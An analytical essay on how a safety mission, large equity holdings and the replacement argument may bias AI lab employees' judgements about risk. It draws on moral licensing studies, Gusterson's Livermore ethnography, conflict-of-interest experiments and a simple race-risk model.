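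At Google DeepMind, the argument that the lab must lead for safety's sake is less prominent. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 in the belief that AGI should be built "safely and deliberately", according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Since September, researchers there have published essays on AGI through the DeepMind Institute, including a case for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. The essays carry a disclaimer that they should not be taken as Google's official view. Google's other businesses can also pay for research, so its staff have less need to believe that safety work depends on selling the model. The mission therefore gives them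 less of an excuse for risky work, and perhaps also less of a promise to cite when they challenge their managers.

### Does a good cause loosen conduct?

Economists have studied a much smaller version of this question. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to transcribe images of short German texts. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They received some of their pay in advance and could cheat, for instance by marking legible images as unreadable. Some learned that their employer was also giving money to charity.

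Workers who knew of their employer's charitable donations were about 20% more likely to cheat. If 30 in 100 would have cheated anyway, 36 would cheat once they knew. The effect was stronger when the employer presented the gift as made on the workers' behalf, which suggests that they took some credit for it and felt that this excused cheating.

The workers in List and Momeni's study did piecework for an employer they would never meet, and they cheated that employer. At an AI lab, the concern is instead that loyal employees will impose risks on outsiders for the company's sake. The charity in the study was also unrelated to the transcription work. List and Momeni show that an employer's good works can make its staff behave worse, but they don't show that a safety mission makes people careless about safety.

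The proposed mechanism is moral licensing, psychologists' term for feeling freer to do something less good after doing something good. The evidence for it has weakened. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), by Irene Blanken and colleagues, found no such effect in three repeats of a well-known experiment in which people who had written about themselves in flattering words then gave less to charity. A year later, members of the same team pooled 91 studies and found an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

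Journals tend to publish positive results, however, which inflates such averages. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the literature using two methods to correct for this bias. One reduced the estimated effect to 0.18 and the other to roughly zero.

A larger meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), covers 111 experiments and 21,770 people. The overall effect was again 0.18, but it was 0.61 when somebody watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody did. Licensing therefore seems to depend more on reputation than on a private sense of virtue. If this carries over to the labs, the employees most at risk are those already known to friends and colleagues as safety people, since others will give them the benefit of the doubt.

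In moral licensing, people do good in one area and let their standards slip in another. But lab employees who believe in the mission see the risky work itself as the good deed. The closest study of people in that position comes from a nuclear weapons laboratory.

### The weapons designers at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, spent the late 1980s among scientists who designed nuclear warheads at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. He had no security clearance and couldn't watch them work, so he lived in the town, interviewed them and joined in their social life. He published the results in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

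Some of the designers were hawks, as Gusterson had expected, but others were liberals, opponents of the Vietnam War or active churchgoers. Almost all accepted what he calls the laboratory's central axiom, that it built nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Some thought their work was more ethical than designing conventional weapons, because armies actually use those.

The axiom could unite people with such different politics because they could accept it for different reasons. Conservatives could value the warheads for holding back the Soviet Union, and liberals could value them for preventing war. The "calculated bet" at Anthropic can also appeal to people with different views. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who fears it will kill everyone can both agree that, if it is coming anyway, careful people should build it.

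Few of the scientists had fully worked out the axiom before they arrived. Many came for interesting physics, excellent equipment and freedom from chasing grants, and life at the laboratory led them to accept it. Investigators examined newcomers' private lives before granting a clearance. Cleared scientists couldn't discuss their work at home, which bound them more closely to their colleagues. The laboratory left ethics to the individual conscience, and people rarely debated it at work.

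Gusterson thought the nuclear tests mattered most. A young designer would spend months or years on a device, defend it before sceptical senior colleagues and then travel to the Nevada desert to see whether it worked. He compared this to a rite of initiation. A successful test established the designer's standing and gave everyone involved a direct experience of controlling the bomb. After enough successful tests, deterrence felt dependable, although showing that a weapon exploded could not show that its existence would prevent a war.

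Safety evaluations play a similar role for AI researchers. When a model passes an evaluation after a fix, the team has learned something real about the model, but may also feel that the company's whole strategy is working, which the evaluation didn't measure.

Gusterson did not conclude that the designers were deluded, and he argued that anti-nuclear activists, whom he studied in the same way, had learned their fear much as the scientists had learned their confidence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so events have not refuted the axiom either. But even people who are right about a mission can misjudge what it requires. The weapons laboratories long resisted a ban on testing, arguing that a reliable deterrent required tests. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992, and the laboratories have since vouched for the arsenal using simulations, inspections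 and smaller experiments.

The parallel has limits. AI staff argue about ethics constantly and in public, which ought to make a comfortable consensus harder to maintain. But their commercial position is worse, because a lab that relies on revenue to fund its mission has to get as many people as possible to use its product, whereas a warhead can serve its purpose by sitting in a silo.

### What a mission does for safety

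A mission can also make a lab safer. Amodei's November essay gives the most detailed account of how this works, and calls the strategy "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, and competitors adopt them. It also attracts recruits through particular responsible practices, and Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, which was roughly Coxon's complaint. He also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

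This is the chief executive's own account, and an outsider can't easily check what rival recruiters thought. But the mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. Anthropic's large share of the signatures on the July letter is also consistent with it. A company with many worried employees should be quicker to notice trouble and more willing to delay a release.

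A written mission also gives people specific promises to hold leaders to, which makes their criticism more precise, whether or not it is fair. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic cites *Core views*, where Anthropic wrote that it should act as if safety might prove essentially unsolvable until it had good evidence otherwise. The critic argues that Anthropic has behaved more like an ordinary frontier lab, and that its leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier forward.

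Leaders can rewrite such texts. Altman expressly allows for this in his principles and promises to be transparent about when and why they change, and the labs have also revised their safety frameworks. A text protects staff only if they notice the revisions and are willing to protest them.

Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret. He writes in the September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that slowing down has become necessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why such a company should decide how fast everyone goes. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Even so, a purely commercial firm in the lead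 would be unlikely to volunteer, as Anthropic has, to let outside evaluators work among its staff.

The fair comparison is with the same company, facing the same investors and rivals, but without a safety mission. Its employees would have fewer grounds for objecting to risky decisions. The mission does net harm only if the comfort it gives people about risky decisions outweighs the risky decisions it prevents. Neither the experiments nor the evidence from Livermore shows which effect is larger.

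### What to expect at the labs

If the mission does encourage self-justification, staff should tend to describe commercial steps as safety steps. Any single description may be accurate, but a sign of self-justification would be staff always concluding that the safest choice is what the company already planned to do. For example, OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 out of caution, and Altman now calls that worry misplaced and credits it with leading to "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt. Both decisions may have been right, but a company that can defend both withholding and releasing models on safety grounds needs to be able to name a profitable step it rejected for safety reasons. One would also expect honest staff to admit sometimes that they did something for the money and that it made the world slightly more dangerous.

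Doubt about the mission probably also feels like a threat to one's character. A person who took a job for the salary can decide that the company does harm without thinking much differently of herself, but someone who turned down other work to protect humanity would have to consider that she has spent years endangering it. She might therefore discuss particular mistakes freely, even harshly, but treat the basic strategy as settled and hear criticism of it as an accusation.

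Askell and colleagues leave room for doubt about Anthropic's strategy, writing that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with it. An employee who still considers a colleague good, wise and reasonable just after that colleague has resigned over the strategy probably won't mistake doubts about it for doubts about her own decency.

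## Does owning shares change what employees believe about risk?

Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic who believe in the mission also own part of their company, and they may lose money if it delays a model for safety reasons. Economists and psychologists have studied how a financial stake affects honest judgement, but mostly with stakes of a few dollars, while an employee's stake in a lab can be worth tens of millions.

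### What the staff own

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. By then employees had options to buy about 1.77 billion shares, and the company had promised them another 1.03 billion as restricted stock units, which become shares once they vest. At the offer price these were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), or an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Most staff probably have much less, because early employees tend to hold far more than recent ones. The average is also before tax and before subtracting what option holders have to pay for their shares. Still, a tenth of the average would be more than most people earn in a lifetime.

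The value of these holdings changes quickly. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Slashdot, *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut*, 2026). Within four trading days the price rose to $115 and fell to $76 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). For an employee with the average holding, that fall was worth about $20 million. By 2 December the shares were back at about $113 (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026).

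After a listing, employees and other insiders usually can't sell their shares until a lock-up period ends. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, former staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares, including those of outside investors, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and the rest in stages after the company reports its earnings. Many employees will therefore be able to see the market price of their shares for months before they can sell them.

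New staff at Anthropic have to stay six months before any shares vest, according to Jacob Coxon, who resigned two months short of that (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). OpenAI had a similar rule, but it cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, and xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). OpenAI presumably had ambitious projects in mind, but the change also protects a new employee who objects to a release, because under the old rule she would have received no shares if she were dismissed in her fifth month.

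OpenAI is still privately owned, so its staff depend on the company to arrange sales of their shares. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Staff had sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, the latter at a valuation of $500 billion. A month after the buyback, investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told staff the company will list in 2027 or sooner.

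Some employees have chosen to keep a larger stake than they needed to. In February 2026, Anthropic was planning to let staff sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for the listing. Keeping their shares proved very profitable. Like the mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak, these employees backed their belief in the business with their own money. They also had more to lose if the company had to slow down.

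### When leaving could cost shares already earned

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which employees are supposed to keep when they leave. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

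Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI had removed the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers and committed not to cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from their existing promises, unless the promise was mutual. Former staff had also worried that OpenAI could exclude them from share sales, leaving them with shares they could hardly sell. OpenAI included them in the August 2026 buyback, which suggests that this threat has receded.

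The old terms also affected people who had no plans to leave. An employee wondering whether her lab was reducing the danger would have learned a lot from colleagues who had concluded it wasn't. If those colleagues had signed, she heard only from people who had stayed. Even if she reasoned fairly, she could have ended up thinking too well of the company.

### What a small stake does to an honest prediction

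In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and the pair then negotiated a settlement for real money, at $1 for every $10,000.

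Before reading the case file, which was the same for both sides, some students learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. Others learned only afterward. In the first group, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did, nearly a fifth of the sum in dispute. In the second group, the gap was about $6,900. The first group failed to settle 28% of the time, and the second 6%. Much of the bias seems to arise while people are taking in the evidence, when those who already have a side notice what helps it.

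A lab employee already owns shares when she reads her model's test results, which is worse than acquiring them afterward. If lab employees are like the students, a company would get a more balanced view by having people with no stake read the results and write down their conclusions before hearing what the team thinks.

Auditors resemble safety researchers more closely than plaintiffs and defendants do, because they are supposed to be impartial when they check a company's accounts for outsiders, even though the company pays them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a business that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of the two. The auditors tended to favour their client, even when they gave a private judgement and had a clear incentive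 to be objective, so they apparently believed what they had told the client.

Working auditors respond in a similar way. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test in which 139 auditors judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined working for an outside party, even though nobody's income depended on the answer.

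### Money or loyalty?

If an imaginary client can have this effect, much of what looks like financial bias may be loyalty, and an Anthropic researcher who gave up her shares might still be biased because she would still work for Anthropic. This partly supports the employee who replied to Carlsmith that friends and status distorted their judgement far more than shares did. As evidence, the employee also said they had never noticed the share price influencing them when they argued for something commercially costly. That is weak evidence, because the auditors presumably didn't notice their clients influencing them either.

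Money can bias people's beliefs even when they have no client or opponent and so no side to be loyal to. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz asked participants to predict an asset's price from a chart of its past. Some stood to gain if the price turned out high and others if it turned out low. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher ones, and paying more for accuracy did not shrink the difference. But Kai Barron found in *Belief Updating* (2021) that people with money riding on an outcome did not favour good news over bad when the evidence consisted of simple statistical signals. The results may differ because a price chart leaves more room for interpretation than a signal whose reliability everyone knows. When lab employees judge whether their company makes the world safer, their evidence is much more like the price chart.

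The most relevant field evidence comes from Google, which for several years ran internal markets where staff bet on company matters such as whether a project would finish on time. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied these markets along with those at Ford and a third firm. The markets generally predicted well, with average squared error up to 25% lower than that of the firms' own experts. But Google's staff overestimated the chance of outcomes that were good for Google. An earlier paper by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that this optimism was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising, and that new employees tended to be on the optimistic side.

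Employees did not receive shares at random, so the study can't separate the effect of owning them from other explanations for employees' optimism. A rising share price sometimes reflects real good news, and it may lift the mood of people who own no shares. New employees might be optimistic because optimists apply to Google. The study does show that professional, numerate staff at a technology company can be too optimistic about their employer even when they are rewarded for accuracy.

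The bias at Google shrank over time, partly because experienced traders bet against it. They could learn from their mistakes because each market ended with a clear answer. But an employee who thinks Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe may never find out whether she was right.

### Listing weaknesses works better than admitting a conflict

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff used the Texas lawsuit again to look for a way to reduce the bias. They told students about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

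Explaining the bias to students did not narrow the gap, apparently because they expected it in their opponent and not in themselves. Having them write the best essay they could for the other side didn't help either. A lab that wants to correct for its employees' stake would therefore gain little from a training course on motivated reasoning. It would do better to have the team that proposes a release write down the weakest points in its own safety argument before anyone decides. An employee could do the same with her reasons for staying at the lab. The students' situation was different, though, because they had only a few dollars at stake in the lawsuit and an opponent was about to point out the weaknesses in their case anyway.

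Employees more often deal with the problem by being open about it, as Carlsmith was, but this has an unexpected drawback. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the other person's guess was, and others according to how high it was. Some of the people guessing knew that their adviser was paid more for a higher guess.

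| | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. They may have felt that they had given fair warning, or they may have been compensating for the scepticism they expected. The people guessing discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were higher than those of people who had no warning. An employee who mentions her shares before defending her company may likewise feel freer to defend it, while her readers don't know how much to discount what she says.

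Disclosing a conflict of interest can still be better than keeping it secret. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. Few lab employees are in that position, because shares make up so much of their pay. Carlsmith considered refusing his shares but decided the sum was too large to turn down casually. He took them for the time being and said he would try to keep his expenses low enough that he could leave, or watch the shares lose their value, without hardship.

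Anthropic has tried to avoid this conflict of interest in how its board is chosen. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect most of the board. This arrangement suggests that the company does not trust shareholders to judge safety without bias. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, some of the people with the most money at stake can overrule the trustees.

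### Does giving the shares away help?

Some employees plan to give most of the money away. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. One employee said in the discussion of Carlsmith's move that they had made a legally binding pledge to donate half their shares and expected to donate most of the rest. The same employee said that Anthropic matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter.

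A pledge to donate shares reduces what an employee personally gains from a high share price, but it also gives her a charitable reason to want one. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $40 million and pledges half. With the company's contribution, charities will receive $80 million. Before the pledge, a safety measure that cut the share price by 10% would have cost her $4 million. Now it would cost her $2 million and the charities $8 million. If she thinks a good charity can save a life for $5,000, the safety measure seems to mean that charities will save 1,600 fewer lives.

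She may also be less suspicious of this motive than of greed. Most people know that wanting a bigger house might bias their judgement, but wanting to save children from malaria feels like a reason to trust oneself. The pledge might therefore make her judgement worse, even though it does a great deal of good.

A thoroughly consistent altruist would value the safety measure at far more than $8 million if she thought it lowered the chance of human extinction by even a tiny amount, since extinction would also kill everyone the charities had saved. But that effect is uncertain and very hard to estimate, whereas anyone can look up the share price, so the malaria donations may easily outweigh the safety measure in her decision when they shouldn't.

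The gifts may still do enough good to outweigh the bias. Carlsmith guesses that many altruists should be glad that various Anthropic employees kept their shares, depending on how much they eventually give and to whom. Some of the money may pay for safety research outside the labs, including work by critics of Anthropic. An employee who also wanted to remove the bias would have to fix the size of the gift, for instance by selling the shares as soon as the rules allow and donating the cash. The employee who doubted that shares affected them had considered irrevocably committing all of theirs to charity, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one person at the company was free of this particular bias.

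### Well-paid people who sound alarmed

The alarm among Anthropic's senior staff counts against the idea that shares make people play down the danger. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) adds further evidence by comparing Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, many of whom had no shares in a frontier lab. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. A few outspoken employees can't represent thousands, but this evidence gives little sign that owning shares makes people think AI is safe.

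This objection is a good one against the simplest version of the theory, but it matters less once the belief that AI is dangerous is separated from the belief that the work should stop. An employee can say that AI might kill everyone at almost no financial cost, because investors have heard it many times and bought the shares anyway. She would put her money at risk if she concluded that her company should stop training larger models, or that she should resign. Marks himself named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building, along with fear of less responsible competitors.

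Critics charge that talk of extinction raises AI companies' valuations, and the same incentive could also influence sincere beliefs. A machine that could wipe out humanity could presumably also do much office work, which would make it commercially valuable, so an employee with shares might have a reason to favour a high estimate of the danger. Her alarm would then result from her financial stake and would not be evidence that her judgment is independent of it.

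Mowshowitz closely read the document Anthropic wrote for investors and found only brief mentions of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. He thinks the company played down the danger considerably to sound like a normal business. He also says it presented AI that improves AI as the core of its plan and warned that it would lose to rivals without such AI. If Anthropic had believed that alarm was good for its share price, it would probably have written more about extinction. It evidently expected investors to pay for capability and to be put off by danger. Lawyers have a large say in such filings, but they usually encourage companies to disclose more hazards, since shareholders can sue over any left out.

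The critics may still be right about individuals. Someone who likes to feel that her work is momentous could overestimate both its promise and its danger, even if she owns no shares.

### Before and after the money arrives

The value of an employee's shares depends mainly on whether her company continues to train and sell models. She can think extinction quite likely and still expect the shares to do well over the next few years. Owning shares should therefore have little effect on her belief about the danger and a larger effect on her belief about whether it is acceptable to take part, a question on which there is also less evidence.

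The effect should be strongest when a large payout is near. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million that vest in four weeks. If she decides today that her work does more harm than good and resigns, she loses them all, but if she reaches that conclusion in five weeks, she keeps them. The evidence about AI will hardly have changed in between, so if her confidence in the company stays high until the shares vest and slips soon afterwards, the money is the more likely cause. The same should hold in the weeks before a share sale or the end of a lock-up, when a safety scandal could lower the price she gets.

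At many companies, shares vest in regular instalments after the initial wait, so no single date matters much. The prediction is therefore easiest to test when a lot of money arrives at once. Anthropic's six-month mark is one such date for new staff, and the lock-up releases this winter are others for people who joined earlier. OpenAI abolished its waiting period, so researchers can compare people who joined shortly before the change with those who joined shortly after. Google DeepMind's staff should show less of the effect at any date, because the share price of Google's parent company depends largely on other businesses.

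Once employees have sold their shares, the money may make it easier for them to believe their work is unsafe, since someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to quarrel with her boss. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* how the new wealth would affect the company's ability to keep its staff. A wave of resignations would not show that the money had changed anyone's beliefs, though, because an employee may have decided to leave months earlier and waited for her shares, without ever deceiving herself about the risk. Testing the idea would require asking the same employees in confidence, before and after the money arrived, how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether their company was making it less likely. If shares affect beliefs as the experiments suggest, their answers about the company should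 change more than their answers about the likelihood of catastrophe.

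## When is "someone worse would build it" a sound reason?

An employee who had sold all her shares could still argue that if her lab stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing. A financial stake may affect how readily an employee believes this, but it might still be true, and if so, it would be a good reason to continue. Whether it is true depends on a few quantities, and fairly small errors in estimating them change the answer.

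### Glover's chemist

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) observes that most people are reluctant to take this kind of excuse seriously but find it very hard to rebut, especially if they think decisions should depend on their consequences. One of the philosopher's examples, according to Pomona College's ethics course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), is a chemist considering a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. The chemist thinks it would be better if nobody did such work, but that the laboratory will hire the next applicant if he turns the job down. Glover accepted that if refusing really changes nothing, taking the job isn't wrong. But he thought people often overlook the difference they make.

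One mistake is to dismiss a contribution because it is small compared with the whole problem. A donor can't end a famine but may save one person. Another is to treat a harm too small to notice as no harm. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates, no villager notices any one theft, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for one lunch. An engineer who shortens a training run by a day is in a similar position. Nobody could detect her effect on when dangerous AI arrives, but a thousand engineers like her could make it arrive noticeably sooner.

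One person's choice can also lead others to make the same one. When a party loses some of its voters, it looks hopeless and loses more, so a vote that doesn't decide this election may still matter. A respected researcher's resignation might likewise make it easier for a colleague to leave, even if the lab fills her post within a month.

The stronger version of the argument, in which the replacement would do more harm, is familiar outside AI. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a halt to arms sales to Saudi Arabia, telling MPs that other Western countries would happily supply the arms instead, with less respect for humanitarian law (quoted in Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*). The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, learns that if he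 refuses a job developing them, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal.

Williams thought it far too simple to tell George that he must take the job. He held that a person has a special responsibility for what he does himself, and can't be expected to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else is about to behave worse. Some critics of the labs similarly hold that nobody should build a machine with a substantial chance of killing everyone, however reckless the next builder may be. If they are right, the replacement argument fails even when it correctly predicts a better outcome. But most lab staff who use the argument claim that their work does make the outcome better, and that claim can be checked separately.

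### The arithmetic

Suppose a careful lab, A, is deciding whether to compete with a less careful rival, B. If A stays out, B leads, and the chance of catastrophe is rB. If A competes, it has a chance *s* of leading in B's place, and the risk is then rA. The extra competition also makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* to the risk whoever is ahead. The total risk if A competes is therefore

s × rA + (1 − s) × rB + d,

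and this is lower than rB only if

s(rB − rA) > d.

Say that A has a 40% chance of leading because it competes, that the risk is 15% if A leads and 30% if B does, and that the extra racing adds 4 percentage points. A's participation then gains 6 points (40% of 15) and costs 4. The total risk falls from 30% to 28%, and A's staff are right to compete. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little it takes to reverse the conclusion:

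| | s | rA | rB | Gain, s(rB − rA) | Cost, d | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A's staff believe | 40% | 15% | 30% | 6 points | 4 points | falls by 2 |
| A is less safe than they think | 40% | 25% | 30% | 2 points | 4 points | rises by 2 |
| B is safer than they think | 40% | 15% | 20% | 2 points | 4 points | rises by 2 |
| A is less likely to lead | 20% | 15% | 30% | 3 points | 4 points | rises by 1 |

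With the original values of *s* and *d*, the two labs' risks must differ by more than 10 points for A to do any good. If the true risk under A's leadership is 21%, staff who put it at 15% will wrongly conclude that A does good. Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than six points, so nobody can claim that precision. A modest bias in favour of one's own lab, or against its rivals, is enough to change the conclusion.

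The argument also depends on which lab would lead if A did not. If it might be a third lab nearly as careful as A, then rB should be an average over the possible leaders, not the figure for the worst one. An employee who considers only the most reckless competitor will overstate what her lab achieves.

The formula leaves out the benefit of any safety research that A publishes and its rivals use. If this research lowered the risk from B by 3 points, it would lower the overall risk by a further 1.8 points, because B still leads 60% of the time. In the case where A's true risk is 25%, the total gain would then be 3.8 points, which would almost offset the loss of 4. Anthropic's staff can fairly say that a calculation based only on who wins misses much of what they are trying to do.

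But the formula also favours A by assuming that only the leader's conduct matters. B might build the same kind of system a few months later, in which case A's success would not have prevented anything. In the extreme case, each lab poses an independent risk. If those risks are 15% and 30%, the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5%, compared with 30% if A had stayed out. The careful lab makes things worse here even if it doesn't speed anyone up. So anyone who relies on the argument needs to explain what the leader would do with its lead, such as building defences against other labs' systems or persuading governments to impose rules on everyone.

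### The company and the employee

The calculation is about a company. An individual employee has a further question to answer, because her lab will carry on without her.

Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally to lab A's work, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If A lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points, it saves 160 million lives on average, and one employee's share is 160,000. If A raises the risk by 2 points, she is responsible for the same number of deaths on average. If she resigns, the lab will hire someone else, so her own effect is only the difference between her and her successor. If that is a twentieth of her contribution, it is still 8,000 lives. That is hard to call "no difference", although she can't tell from her position whether those lives are saved or lost.

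The labs offer researchers enormous sums because good ones are scarce. An employee can't consistently believe both that she deserves her shares because few people could do her job and that refusing the job would achieve nothing because someone just as good would take it. A recruiter or an accountant could make the replacement argument more honestly than a star researcher. But a safety researcher who is hard to replace has a better reason to stay than one who isn't, provided her work does what she thinks it does.

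### Each lab thinks it is the careful one

B's staff may have made the reverse estimate, putting their own lab's risk at 15% and A's at 30%. The two estimates can't both be right. If each lab's risk is actually 22.5%, neither reduces the risk by beating the other, and their rushing does harm with no benefit to offset it.

AI labs differ in what they test, what they publish and how much they spend on security, so one of them is presumably the most careful. But an employee's confidence that it is hers is very weak evidence if her counterparts at other labs feel just as sure on similar grounds. She needs evidence that would also persuade someone at another lab, such as a safeguard that her lab has and theirs lacks.

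### Mice, vaccines and the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they expect others to do the harm anyway. In the best-known experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants could either save a mouse's life or take money and have it killed. They were substantially more willing to kill the mouse when trading in a market than when deciding alone, according to Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013).

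Falk and Szech's experiment is rather weak evidence about the replacement argument. Sellers may have given in because they expected a competitor to make the sale if they held out, but Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir obtained the same main result and traced it to repetition. The traders had many chances to give in, while the people deciding alone had one. Later experiments test the replacement argument more directly.

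In one of these, by Falk and colleagues, 124 people decided alone whether to receive €10 and let a mouse be gassed, after watching a video of how it would die. Another 128 decided in groups of eight. Each person who agreed to the killing received €10, and if even one member of a group agreed, all eight of its mice died. Among those deciding alone, 46.0% agreed, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The less likely someone thought it that their own choice would matter, the more likely they were to take the money. (The mice were laboratory surplus that would otherwise all have been killed, so the experiment saved a good many. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

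In every group, all the mice died. The researchers estimate that if each participant had decided alone about eight mice, about 9% would have chosen to kill them. So eight people, most of whom would have spared the mice if deciding alone, can together kill them all, and each can correctly say that refusing would have been pointless. An industry could presumably build something that very few of its members would have built alone.

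A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. The effect appeared again and grew when participants played a second time. When people chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that an earlier player had taken it.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people used the excuse when no social norm existed, but not when a norm condemned the selfish choice. In the published version (2023), they concluded only that their data fit the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's influence.

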